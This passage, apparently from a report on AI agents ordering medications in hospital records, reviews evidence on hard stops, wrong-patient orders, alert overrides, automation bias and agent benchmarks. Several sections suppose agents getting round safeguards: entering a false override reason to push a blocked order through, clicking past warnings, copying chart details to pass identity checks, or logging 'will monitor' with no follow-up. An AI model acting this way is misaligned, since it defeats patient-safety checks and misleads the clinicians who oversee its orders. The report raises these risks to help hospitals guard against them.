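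An agent limited to a well-designed order set cannot invent a dose or a route. It can still pick the wrong set, and any flaw in the set carries over to every order the agent makes from it. Corollary orders, a feature of advanced decision support, help by prompting for something that should accompany the order just placed, such as the magnesium missing in McGreevey's case.

### Hard stops

A hard stop blocks an order instead of only warning about it. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the best evidence on hard stops, a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely.

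The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 residents and nurse practitioners to two groups. For one group, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs. Clinicians could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. For the other group, the hospital kept its usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the clinician about the risk.

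The hard stop had a large effect. Clinicians did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the group without the hard stop. The ten-minute limit may undercount the orders that pharmacists stopped, since some of their calls could have come later. The effect of the hard stop also declined after the first three months.

The hospital's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the hard stop to half the clinicians. After six months, the board halted the trial because the hard stop had disrupted treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got the preventive course they needed. The other two went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed.

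It isn't clear that the hard stop did more harm than good. The researchers counted delayed treatments but did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented. The trial does show that a block can harm patients by stopping orders they need. Other alerts have had side effects too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found better prescribing in almost all of them, but surgical infections rose in one hospital after an alert that encouraged shorter courses of antibiotics.

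An agent could worsen both problems seen in the trial. If the agent stops working when the EHR refuses an order, nobody may call the pharmacy, and the patient waits as those four did. If the agent can fill in the reason for an override, it might enter the pneumonia exception just to get the order through. A hospital could allow only human users to override a refusal and alert a named clinician whenever an order is blocked.

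Some hard stops avoid the issue by removing the dangerous option. Co and colleagues give the example of vincristine, a cancer drug that kills patients if injected into the spinal fluid. Some hospitals' software offers it only as an injection or infusion into a vein. Other hard stops cap the dose or frequency of certain drugs. These limits do not interrupt anyone, and they apply regardless of who is ordering or why. They suit drugs for which no patient needs the blocked option, unlike the antibiotic in the Philadelphia trial.

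### Orders for the wrong patient

An order that is right for one patient can be dangerous if it is entered in another patient's chart. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, one doctor described clicking on a patient's name and later realising that the previous patient's record was still open. Allergy and dose checks often miss such errors because an ordinary drug at an ordinary dose may not conflict with anything in the wrong patient's record.

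For a long time hospitals had little idea how often clinicians placed orders for the wrong patient. The **retract-and-reorder measure** detects likely cases by searching the software's logs for a clinician who places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and then places the same order for a different patient within another ten minutes. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, telephoned clinicians soon after such events and confirmed that 170 of 223 (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

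Clinicians at four hospitals placed an estimated 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders, with one in 37 admitted patients affected. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such orders per hospital per year.

The interviews also showed that interruptions caused 80.6% of the errors (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). A doctor opens one chart, answers a question about another patient, and goes back to the wrong record. Clicking on the neighbouring name in a list, which many people had assumed was the cause, explained only 10.6%.

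Adelman and colleagues then tested two ways to make clinicians check the patient's identity before ordering, in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Having to click to confirm the patient's name, sex and age reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%. Having to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen opened reduced the odds by 41%. Clinicians can click a button out of habit, but typing the details forces them to remember whom they meant to treat.

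Near misses also fell by 35% in an eight-week project that required doctors to re-enter identifying details, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system when the chart had a photo of the patient. That study was not randomised, so patients with photos may have differed in other ways. In newborn intensive care, replacing names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with "Wendysgirl Jackson" reduced the odds of retract-and-reorder events by 36%, according to Columbia University.

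Limiting clinicians to one open chart at a time, as US safety guidance used to recommend, did not reduce wrong-patient orders in a trial that Adelman's group published in 2019. The trial included 3,356 clinicians and more than 12 million orders. Clinicians limited to one chart placed wrong-patient orders in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions, compared with 88.0 for those allowed up to four. Those allowed up to four still completed two-thirds of their sessions with only one open, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

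Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain that the revised guidance drops the one-chart rule and recommends photos and electronic wristbands. Clinicians had reported getting round the rule by borrowing colleagues' logins or giving verbal orders, both of which carry their own risks.

The retract-and-reorder measure would be a poor way to monitor an agent because it finds only errors that the person ordering notices and corrects within minutes. If an agent ordered potassium for the wrong patient and never noticed, the measure would miss the error. It also excludes computer-generated orders, which could include everything the agent orders. Spector and colleagues suggest extending the method to orders that a different clinician cancels and corrects, which would be much more useful for monitoring agents.

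### Pharmacists and bar codes

Software alerts can help pharmacists catch wrong prescriptions, but some still get through. In *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown to pharmacists, all five studies reported improvements. In one of them, a randomised trial of alerts based on laboratory results, 49% of the targeted prescriptions had an unsuitable drug or dose without the alerts, compared with 33% with them.

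Giving pharmacists a larger role may not be enough. Half the units in the second phase of Bates's study combined order entry with a team programme that changed the pharmacists' role, and they did no better than units with order entry alone. A pharmacist who checks an agent's order also relies on the same chart, so a missing result could mislead both.

The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug at the bedside, and the software compares them with the order. In 2025, 93% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for bedside scanning, up from 47% in 2018, according to TechTarget. Weatherford and colleagues report that scanning reduces wrong-patient errors. In one analysis of blood samples, tubes containing the wrong patient's blood were less than a third as common at sites that used electronic identification. Staff can bypass the check by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from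 the bed.

Scanning checks that the drug and the patient match the order, but it doesn't check whether the order is correct. If an agent orders 300 mEq of potassium instead of 30 and everyone approves it, the scanner will still confirm that the nurse has the right drug for the right patient. If the agent puts an order in the wrong chart, the scanner will confirm a match for the patient whose chart it is in.

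### Do the checks run when an agent orders?

The Leapfrog scores cover only orders that a clinician types in on screen. The same checks may not run on an order that an agent sends through an interface, and whether they do may differ between vendors, or between hospitals with the same vendor.

The outcome is least uncertain when the agent pends an order for a doctor to sign, because the EHR can run its checks and show the doctor any warnings when the doctor opens it. If the agent creates an active order directly, nobody is at the screen. The EHR might reject a dangerous order, return a warning to the agent, or accept the order without checking it. CDS Hooks advice services may not help, since the EHR normally contacts them while a doctor is working on screen. An agent that operates the EHR's screens would get the usual warnings, but the agent would decide whether to click past them.

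A hospital can check whether its warnings also apply to an agent's orders by entering the same dangerous orders twice in its test system, once on screen and once through the agent's account. The agent bypasses any warning that appears only on screen. Co and colleagues recommend testing AI applications for medication ordering at least once a year, in much the same way as Leapfrog tests hospitals. Testing after every update to the agent or the EHR would be safer.

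### Human slips and wrong plans

Spector and colleagues distinguish between errors of execution, such as clicking on the wrong drug, and errors of planning, in which someone correctly carries out the wrong plan. Identity checks are meant to catch errors of execution, and they work because the doctor knows who the patient should be and only needs a reminder. An agent could pass the check every time, even in the wrong chart, by copying the initials, sex and age from the open chart.

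| Safeguard | Could it catch an agent's wrong order? |
|---|---|
| Allergy, interaction and dose checks | Yes, if they run on the agent's orders and a person or fixed rule acts on the warning |
| Duplicate check | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Limits built into the order catalogue | Yes, if the interface enforces the same limits |
| Re-entering the patient's details | Not if the agent fills them in |
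| Patient photo | Only if a clinician reviews the order and recognises the mistake |
| Pharmacist's review | Yes, if the chart contains the information that shows the error |
| Bar-code scan | No, unless the drug or patient at the bedside fails to match the order |

Hospitals could replace the identity check with one that suits software. When a clinician asks an agent to treat a patient, the system could store that patient's record number and reject orders for anyone else. This would not help if the clinician started the task from the wrong chart, so the clinician may still need to type in the patient's details.

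Wrong plans are harder to catch. Suppose an agent reads yesterday's potassium level of 3.2, misses this morning's normal result, and orders 30 mEq of potassium by mouth. The order is for the right patient, who has no allergy to it and no other potassium order. The dose is within range, and the bar code matches. A simple rule that checked the latest potassium result before releasing the order would catch this mistake, but someone at the hospital would have to think of the rule first.

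## Why are most alerts overridden, and would clinicians check an agent's orders more carefully?

Clinicians override most drug warnings and go ahead with the order. Often they are right to, because the warning doesn't matter for that patient. But people who click past dozens of pointless warnings also click past some important ones. Similarly, a doctor who signs dozens of correct orders from an agent may stop checking them for errors.

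### How often clinicians override warnings

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Override rates seem to have changed little since. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

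A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. To assess whether overrides are appropriate, researchers have pharmacists or physicians compare them with the patients' charts and with prescribing guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies, in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Doctors most often said they overrode an alert because they would monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before.

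The type of warning explains much of this spread. At one 793-bed teaching hospital in the review, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. About 60% of those overrides were appropriate, but that share varied greatly by type of alert.

| Reason for the warning | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
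| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Interaction | 62% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% |

Doctors at this hospital lost almost nothing by ignoring duplicate warnings, but they were nearly always wrong to ignore a warning to change a drug because of the patient's kidneys.

Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. In a study of intensive care patients, about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with an actual or potential drug injury. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes, and estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An override rate is therefore a poor measure of how many patients are harmed.

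### Too many warnings, and too few that matter

The usual explanation for overrides is **alert fatigue**, in which clinicians pay less attention to warnings because there are many and most do not matter. Researchers use the term far more often than they measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to tell whether clinicians had alert fatigue.

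Ray and colleagues also explain why an override rate is a poor measure of whether doctors have stopped paying attention to warnings. Doctors who had stopped paying attention should override every type of warning about equally often. In practice, doctors override some types more than others, so they may be misjudging particular warnings rather than ignoring all of them. Showing fewer warnings can help tired doctors, but doctors who underestimate a dangerous interaction may need a clearer explanation of it. Instead of relying on the override rate, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a known starting point.

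One proposed cause of alert fatigue is that doctors get more warnings than they can think about. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Each year, a typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and blood tests, and nearly 1,000 drug alerts.

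Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. A clinician who would normally accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit, and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, so patient load seems to matter less than the number of reminders per visit.

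Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, so differences between their patients could explain part of the effect, although the analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were. The drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to a warning and respond to it less over time. They found no such pattern in responses to six newly introduced reminders. Six is a small number, though, and they cite another study in which responses to an alert about joining clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

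The other proposed cause is that most warnings are false alarms. This can happen even with good software, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones. It would then produce 9 correct warnings and 99 false alarms.

real warnings = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false warnings = 990 × 0.1 = 99

share of warnings that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

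A doctor who dismissed all 108 warnings without reading them would be right 99 times. If only 1 order in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be about 100 false warnings for each real one.

Making the software sensitive enough to catch all 10 dangerous orders would raise the share of real warnings only from 8% to 9%. But if it flagged 1% of safe orders instead of 10%, nearly half of its warnings would be real. Hospitals that want doctors to read warnings therefore gain most by removing the false ones.

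### What happens when hospitals remove warnings

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. Their hospital then removed two types of alert, which had produced about 13,000 alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that these alerts had very little effect. The result is weaker evidence that removing them was safe, because losing an alert that prevented one serious injury a year would hardly change the prescribing data.

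A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence. The researchers limited drug interaction warnings to combinations they considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, this reduced the use of high-risk combinations by 12% compared with the units' previous practice. Only five of the units had shown interaction warnings before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing warnings in the other four.

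In Ancker's study, more than a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts were repeats. A hospital could also suppress a repeated warning if nothing relevant in the chart has changed, but it should show the warning again if, for example, the patient's kidney function has worsened.

Many allergy alerts are also avoidable. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records showing that a patient has tolerated a drug to look for false alerts, and warns that such alerts can make overriding a habit. Hospitals can safely suppress these alerts only if the record of tolerance is reliable, which is another reason to restrict who can edit it.

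Some alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about medications at hospital admission that appeared when outpatient staff opened the chart. Another, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses in the problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. Closer attention from doctors would not make these alerts useful, so someone has to repair them.

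Doctors pay more attention to warnings that are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on alerts that appeared only if a genetic test showed that the patient clears certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts (63%). The rate was 40% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 96% for the rest. Doctors seem to have treated earlier use as evidence that the drug was safe. That is often sensible, but it can be wrong if the dose is higher this time or the patient's kidneys have deteriorated.

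### Why doctors accept suggestions

Clinicians who override four out of five warnings would not necessarily be as sceptical of an AI agent, because in both cases the easiest choice is to let the order go ahead. Overriding a warning lets a doctor keep their own plan, and signing an agent's pended order saves them from working out an alternative to a plan that is already complete.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The missing magnesium in McGreevey's potassium case resembles the second.

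In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

With the system, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The risk was in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 65% of these cases. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

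The numbers are small, and the physicians decided which sources were supportive, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. The result still raises concerns about agents that justify their orders. A note reading "potassium 3.2, replacement protocol applies" with a link to the laboratory result looks like a reason to sign, but a correctly linked result may be out of date.

The physicians in Chanda's experiment also had an advantage that a doctor signing orders may lack, because they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A doctor who opens an inbox of pended orders sees the agent's dose first. Hospitals could have doctors enter their own dose before seeing the agent's for a few dangerous drugs, but this would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

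Low overall rates of automation bias can be misleading. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice, and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). That rate includes assessments where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. In Chanda's experiment, physicians abandoned a correct answer in only 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those where they had been right and the AI was wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether sign-off works needs the rate for decisions where the clinician was right and the AI was wrong.

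Under time pressure, the pathologists did not accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it, their estimates were further from the truth. The size of an error also matters in a drug order, because signing for 40 mEq of potassium instead of 30 is usually a less serious mistake than signing for 300.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar effect in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made a right decision far more likely, while wrong support made accuracy lower than when people worked alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which bad advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI, so training may be a weak remedy. It also describes a study in which doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found fewer precancerous growths without it, with detection falling from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study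 compared two periods, so something else may have changed, but it raises the possibility that doctors who rarely choose doses themselves will get worse at spotting a bad one.

### How clinicians review AI drafts

Clinicians don't accept everything AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so they had many pointless drafts to look through. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live trials used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

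These findings are only mildly reassuring about orders. A clinician can ignore a drafted message because it is too long or sounds wrong, without checking it for medical errors, and type a short reply instead. Orders are brief and standardised, so a wrong potassium dose looks the same as a right one except for the number.

Clinicians accept more of what AI writes when it drafts their notes. In a 16-week trial in Australia, they filed 58% of AI-drafted notes without any changes (*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*), though some outputs contained incorrect or invented information. The 58% could mean that most drafts were good, or that clinicians did not read them closely. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* says that edit rates in general are ambiguous in this way, and that reviewers are often wrong themselves. In a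 study of AI that extracted data on hospital quality, human reviewers' mistakes accounted for nearly half of their disagreements with the AI.

To learn how carefully doctors check an agent's orders, a hospital could have independent experts review a sample of the orders that doctors signed unchanged, since counting edits can't settle the question. It could also plant wrong orders among the pended ones for fictional patients in a test system and count how many of the wrong orders doctors sign. The result would be a best case, since the doctors would know it was a test.

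Careful review reduces errors but takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and omissions were especially hard to notice. Correcting messages also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool for comparing AI-generated replies with doctors' own, in a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

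*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* calls clinicians' oversight of AI notes a "fragile safeguard", because clinicians can be accountable for a note without being able to see what it leaves out. A clinician reviewing a visit note at least attended the visit, but a doctor who signs an agent's overnight potassium orders may not have seen the patients since the day before.

### When a prompt steers the prescription

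Drug companies have paid for prompts in health records, expecting doctors to follow them. In January 2020, the record software company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid company in return for using its software to influence prescribing.

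Practice Fusion asked an opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 similar arrangements with drug companies, but Practice Fusion's admissions in the criminal case do not cover those.

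The settlement shows what the two companies believed and how much that belief was worth to one of them, but not how many extra prescriptions the alert caused. The Department of Justice says doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts, but some would have written them anyway.

*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* provides data on how an alert affected prescribing, which the settlement does not. After a health system introduced an alert about sinus infections, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Aspects of sinus infection care that the alert did not target hardly changed, so the alert probably caused most of the improvement. Half the clinicians' responses took seven seconds or less. A prompt can therefore change a prescription within seconds, whether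 it promotes good treatment or a sponsor's product.

An agent that pends orders could steer doctors more strongly than an alert, because it supplies a finished prescription rather than just advice. Bias would also be harder to detect. Investigators could read the wording of Practice Fusion's alert and the rule that triggered it, but an agent's preference for one painkiller might become visible only across thousands of orders. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before the company used it. Hospitals could ask agent vendors for a similar guarantee, and compare the drugs an agent proposes with those doctors chose before it was introduced.

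### A thousand orders to sign

Suppose an agent pends 1,000 orders and 10 of them (1%) are wrong. The table shows the result if doctors catch 30%, 60% or 90% of the wrong orders, assuming that catching more takes longer.

| Share of wrong orders caught | Reading time per order | Total reading time | Wrong orders signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours | 7 |
| 60% | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours | 4 |
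| 90% | 2 minutes | 33.3 hours | 1 |

The reading times are guesses, except for the five seconds, which is close to the time doctors spend on a warning. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose inpatient staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 alerts, an average of 4.8 seconds each.

All three catch rates are plausible. The lowest is close to 35%, the share of cases in which Chanda's physicians resisted wrong advice that seemed to have a source. The middle one is close to their overall rate of 65%, and the highest is close to the 88% reduction in errors when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. None of these studies involved drug orders, so a hospital would need to measure its own rate.

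Reading each order for two minutes instead of five seconds prevents six more wrong orders and takes about 32 more hours of doctors' time. That would be worth it if the six were tenfold potassium overdoses, but not if they were vitamin tablets ordered for the evening instead of the morning. Because the harm varies this much, it makes little sense to spend the same time reading every order.

Doctors could save time by concentrating on suspicious orders. Suppose a set of fixed rules picks out 100 of the 1,000 orders, and these include 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Doctors spend two minutes on each of the 100 and five seconds on each of the rest. If their catch rates match the table, they catch about 7.8 wrong orders in 4.6 hours. Spending 30 seconds on every order takes almost twice as long and catches only 6. But doctors might come to trust the orders that the rules did not pick out, and catch fewer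 than 30% of the errors among them.

Reviewers also refuse some correct orders. If they refused 2% of them, about 20 patients would have their treatment delayed or changed unnecessarily, twice as many as the agent's original errors would have affected. The Philadelphia warfarin trial showed that such delays can be serious.

A more accurate agent would help, but probably by less than its error rate suggests. If 1 order in 1,000 were wrong and doctors caught only 30% of the errors, an average of 0.7 wrong orders per 1,000 would get through. But doctors would see 999 good orders for each bad one, and it is hard to keep looking for something so rare. They might catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improved, and they would be least prepared for an error just after an update made the agent worse.

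### Who should answer a warning about an agent's order?

A doctor who places an order both chooses the drug and answers any warning about it. When an agent places the order, the hospital could have the agent answer the warning, or send it to the doctor who will sign the order or to a pharmacist.

Sending every warning to the doctor is the simplest choice, but Ancker's results suggest that doctors will pay less attention to all warnings if the agent's are added to their own. In the earlier example, 1,000 orders produced 108 warnings, of which 9 were real. Hospitals should therefore remove useless warnings before they connect an agent that places many orders.

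The doctor may also lack the information to judge a warning about an agent's order. Someone who chose a drug usually knows why and can tell whether a warning changes the decision, but a doctor who has only glanced at an agent's order must first work out what it was for. However, the doctor may be more willing to give up the agent's choice, having no pride invested in it. The agent can help by showing relevant facts beside the warning, such as the latest kidney results with their dates.

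The best argument for having agents answer the warnings is that they do not get tired. An agent could read the 108th warning as thoroughly as the first, look up whether the patient has taken the drug before, and check every relevant result. Suppose it correctly dismissed 95 of the 99 false warnings and wrongly dismissed 1 of the 9 real ones. The doctor would receive 12 warnings, 8 of them real, and would have good reason to read each one.

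An agent doesn't tire, but it can make the same mistake every time. If it dismissed kidney warnings whenever a patient had "tolerated" potassium before, it would dismiss them for every such patient whose kidneys had since failed. When an agent answers warnings about its own orders, the misreading that led to an order may also lead it to reject the warning.

Agents can get worse without anyone noticing, too. Sánchez writes that fatigue and interruptions impair human reasoning, while software gives steady results but can become less accurate as patients or diseases change. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose accuracy declined in routine use without anyone detecting it. Language models are not perfectly steady, because they can give different answers when run again on the same chart.

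The most common reason given for overriding an alert is "will monitor". A doctor who enters it might remember to check on the patient, but an agent could enter it for every patient without anyone planning to check. The software could reject this reason unless the agent had also prepared an order for the necessary blood test and named a clinician to receive the result.

Pharmacists may be the best people to handle the serious warnings. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, doctors at a specialty hospital revised 41% of the prescriptions that software had flagged, but accepted 160 of 220 objections from pharmacists (73%). The pharmacists may have objected only to the clearest errors, so the comparison does not prove that a human objection is more persuasive. But the difference is consistent with doctors having learned that most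 automatic warnings are wrong.

The share of overrides that are appropriate suggests which warnings an agent could answer and which need a person. When nearly all overrides are appropriate, as with duplicate warnings at the teaching hospital, the hospital should improve the rule so that it triggers fewer warnings. An agent could answer the remaining warnings, with a pharmacist checking a sample. When most overrides are wrong, as with kidney warnings, only a person should be able to dismiss the warning.

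The sample needs to be large enough to reveal a repeated mistake. If the agent dismissed 96 warnings a day, one of them wrongly, a pharmacist who checked 10 of the dismissals would have about a 10% chance of seeing the error that day, and would see about three such errors in a month of daily checks. Three wrong dismissals of the same kind should be enough reason to suspend the agent's permission to answer that type of warning and to search for the other 27.

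## How reliably do AI agents write orders in tests?

How much checking an agent's orders need depends on how often they are wrong and how dangerous the mistakes are. Hospitals and vendors have published little about this, so most of the evidence comes from tests on simulated records. Agents do well in these tests when an order is simple and the request says exactly what to order. In a May 2026 test of longer tasks taken from real consultations, the best model fully completed fewer than half.

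### How the tests work

Researchers copy real patients' data, without names or other identifiers, onto a server that accepts the same FHIR requests as a hospital's record system. They give the agent a task, such as checking a potassium level and ordering a replacement if it is low. The agent sends read or write requests until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. A grader then scores the attempt by comparing a looked-up answer with the correct one, or by checking details of an order such as the patient, drug and dose. Some tests also use a language model to grade the agent's reasoning and notes.

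Jiang and colleagues released MedAgentBench in January 2025. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks. In half of them, the agent only has to report information, such as a patient's latest magnesium level or average blood glucose. The other half can involve writing to the record, such as recording a blood pressure, ordering a test or drug, or referring the patient to a surgeon. Agents get one attempt at each task.

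The best of the 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.7% of the tasks. It succeeded on 85.3% of the reading tasks but only 54.0% of the writing tasks. Most models did better at reading, but three did better at writing, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which completed 71.3% of the writing tasks and 52.7% of the reading tasks. Claude completed every one-step task but only 23.3% of those with three or more steps.

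Some of these failures had little to do with medicine. Agents had to write each web request themselves in an exact format, and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid requests in 54% of cases, often by wrapping them in extra text. Eric Chen and colleagues later built a second version with better instructions, worked examples, a memory and tools that write the requests for the agent. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Patient, Different Order* that this version scored 91% with GPT-4.1.

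A score of 91% is very weak evidence about prescribing. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, notes that only three of the original 300 tasks require a medication order. An agent could get all three wrong and still score 99%. In most of the potassium and magnesium tasks, the patient's level is high enough that the agent should order nothing.

### Whole consultations instead of single orders

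*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer tasks. They are adapted from 100 cases, across 21 specialties, in which a primary care doctor sent a specialist a written question and the specialist read the chart and replied. An agent has to find and interpret the relevant results, place any orders and write a note, which takes 27 requests on average. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

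The server in this test carries out the agent's writes, so the grader can check the record for the order. Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. GPT-5.5 completed 54.9% of the tasks about investigating a problem, but only 41.0% of those about prescribing and 40.7% about planning treatment.

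An agent fails a task if it fails any one checkpoint, so these scores are lower than the agents' pass rates on individual checkpoints. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If GPT-5.5 had the same independent chance of passing each one, a chance of 89% would produce its score.

0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46

The checkpoints aren't fully independent, since a wrong diagnosis tends to cause failures at later ones. But the calculation still explains how an agent can pass most checkpoints and finish fewer than half its tasks. Liu and colleagues don't report a score for doctors working under the same rules, so the 46.3% doesn't show how far agents are behind doctors.

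Clinical reasoning accounted for the largest share of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints (42.5%), followed by the written note (28.1%), orders and other actions (19.4%), and finding data (10.0%). These are shares of the failures, so they don't show that agents place orders more reliably than they reason. The agent usually reached the right general conclusion but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When it failed on an order, it had usually named the order in its note but never created it in the record.

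One case combined several of these errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were making too little cortisol. Her glands still made aldosterone, the hormone that controls salt balance. The agent misread a blood test as showing that she lacked this hormone too, and recommended a drug to replace it. The drug can raise blood pressure and lower potassium, and she already had high blood pressure. The agent's plan also called for an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never placed it.

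These scores probably understate what the newest models can do. GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a month later, completed 46.3%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. Liu and colleagues have published the tasks and software, so a hospital can and should rerun the test on the model it plans to use.

### When the doctor's request is vague

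Doctors usually phrase requests less carefully than test writers do. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,296 requests, split into 324 sessions of four. Later requests often depend on earlier ones, and the agent may need to question a simulated patient as well as search the record.

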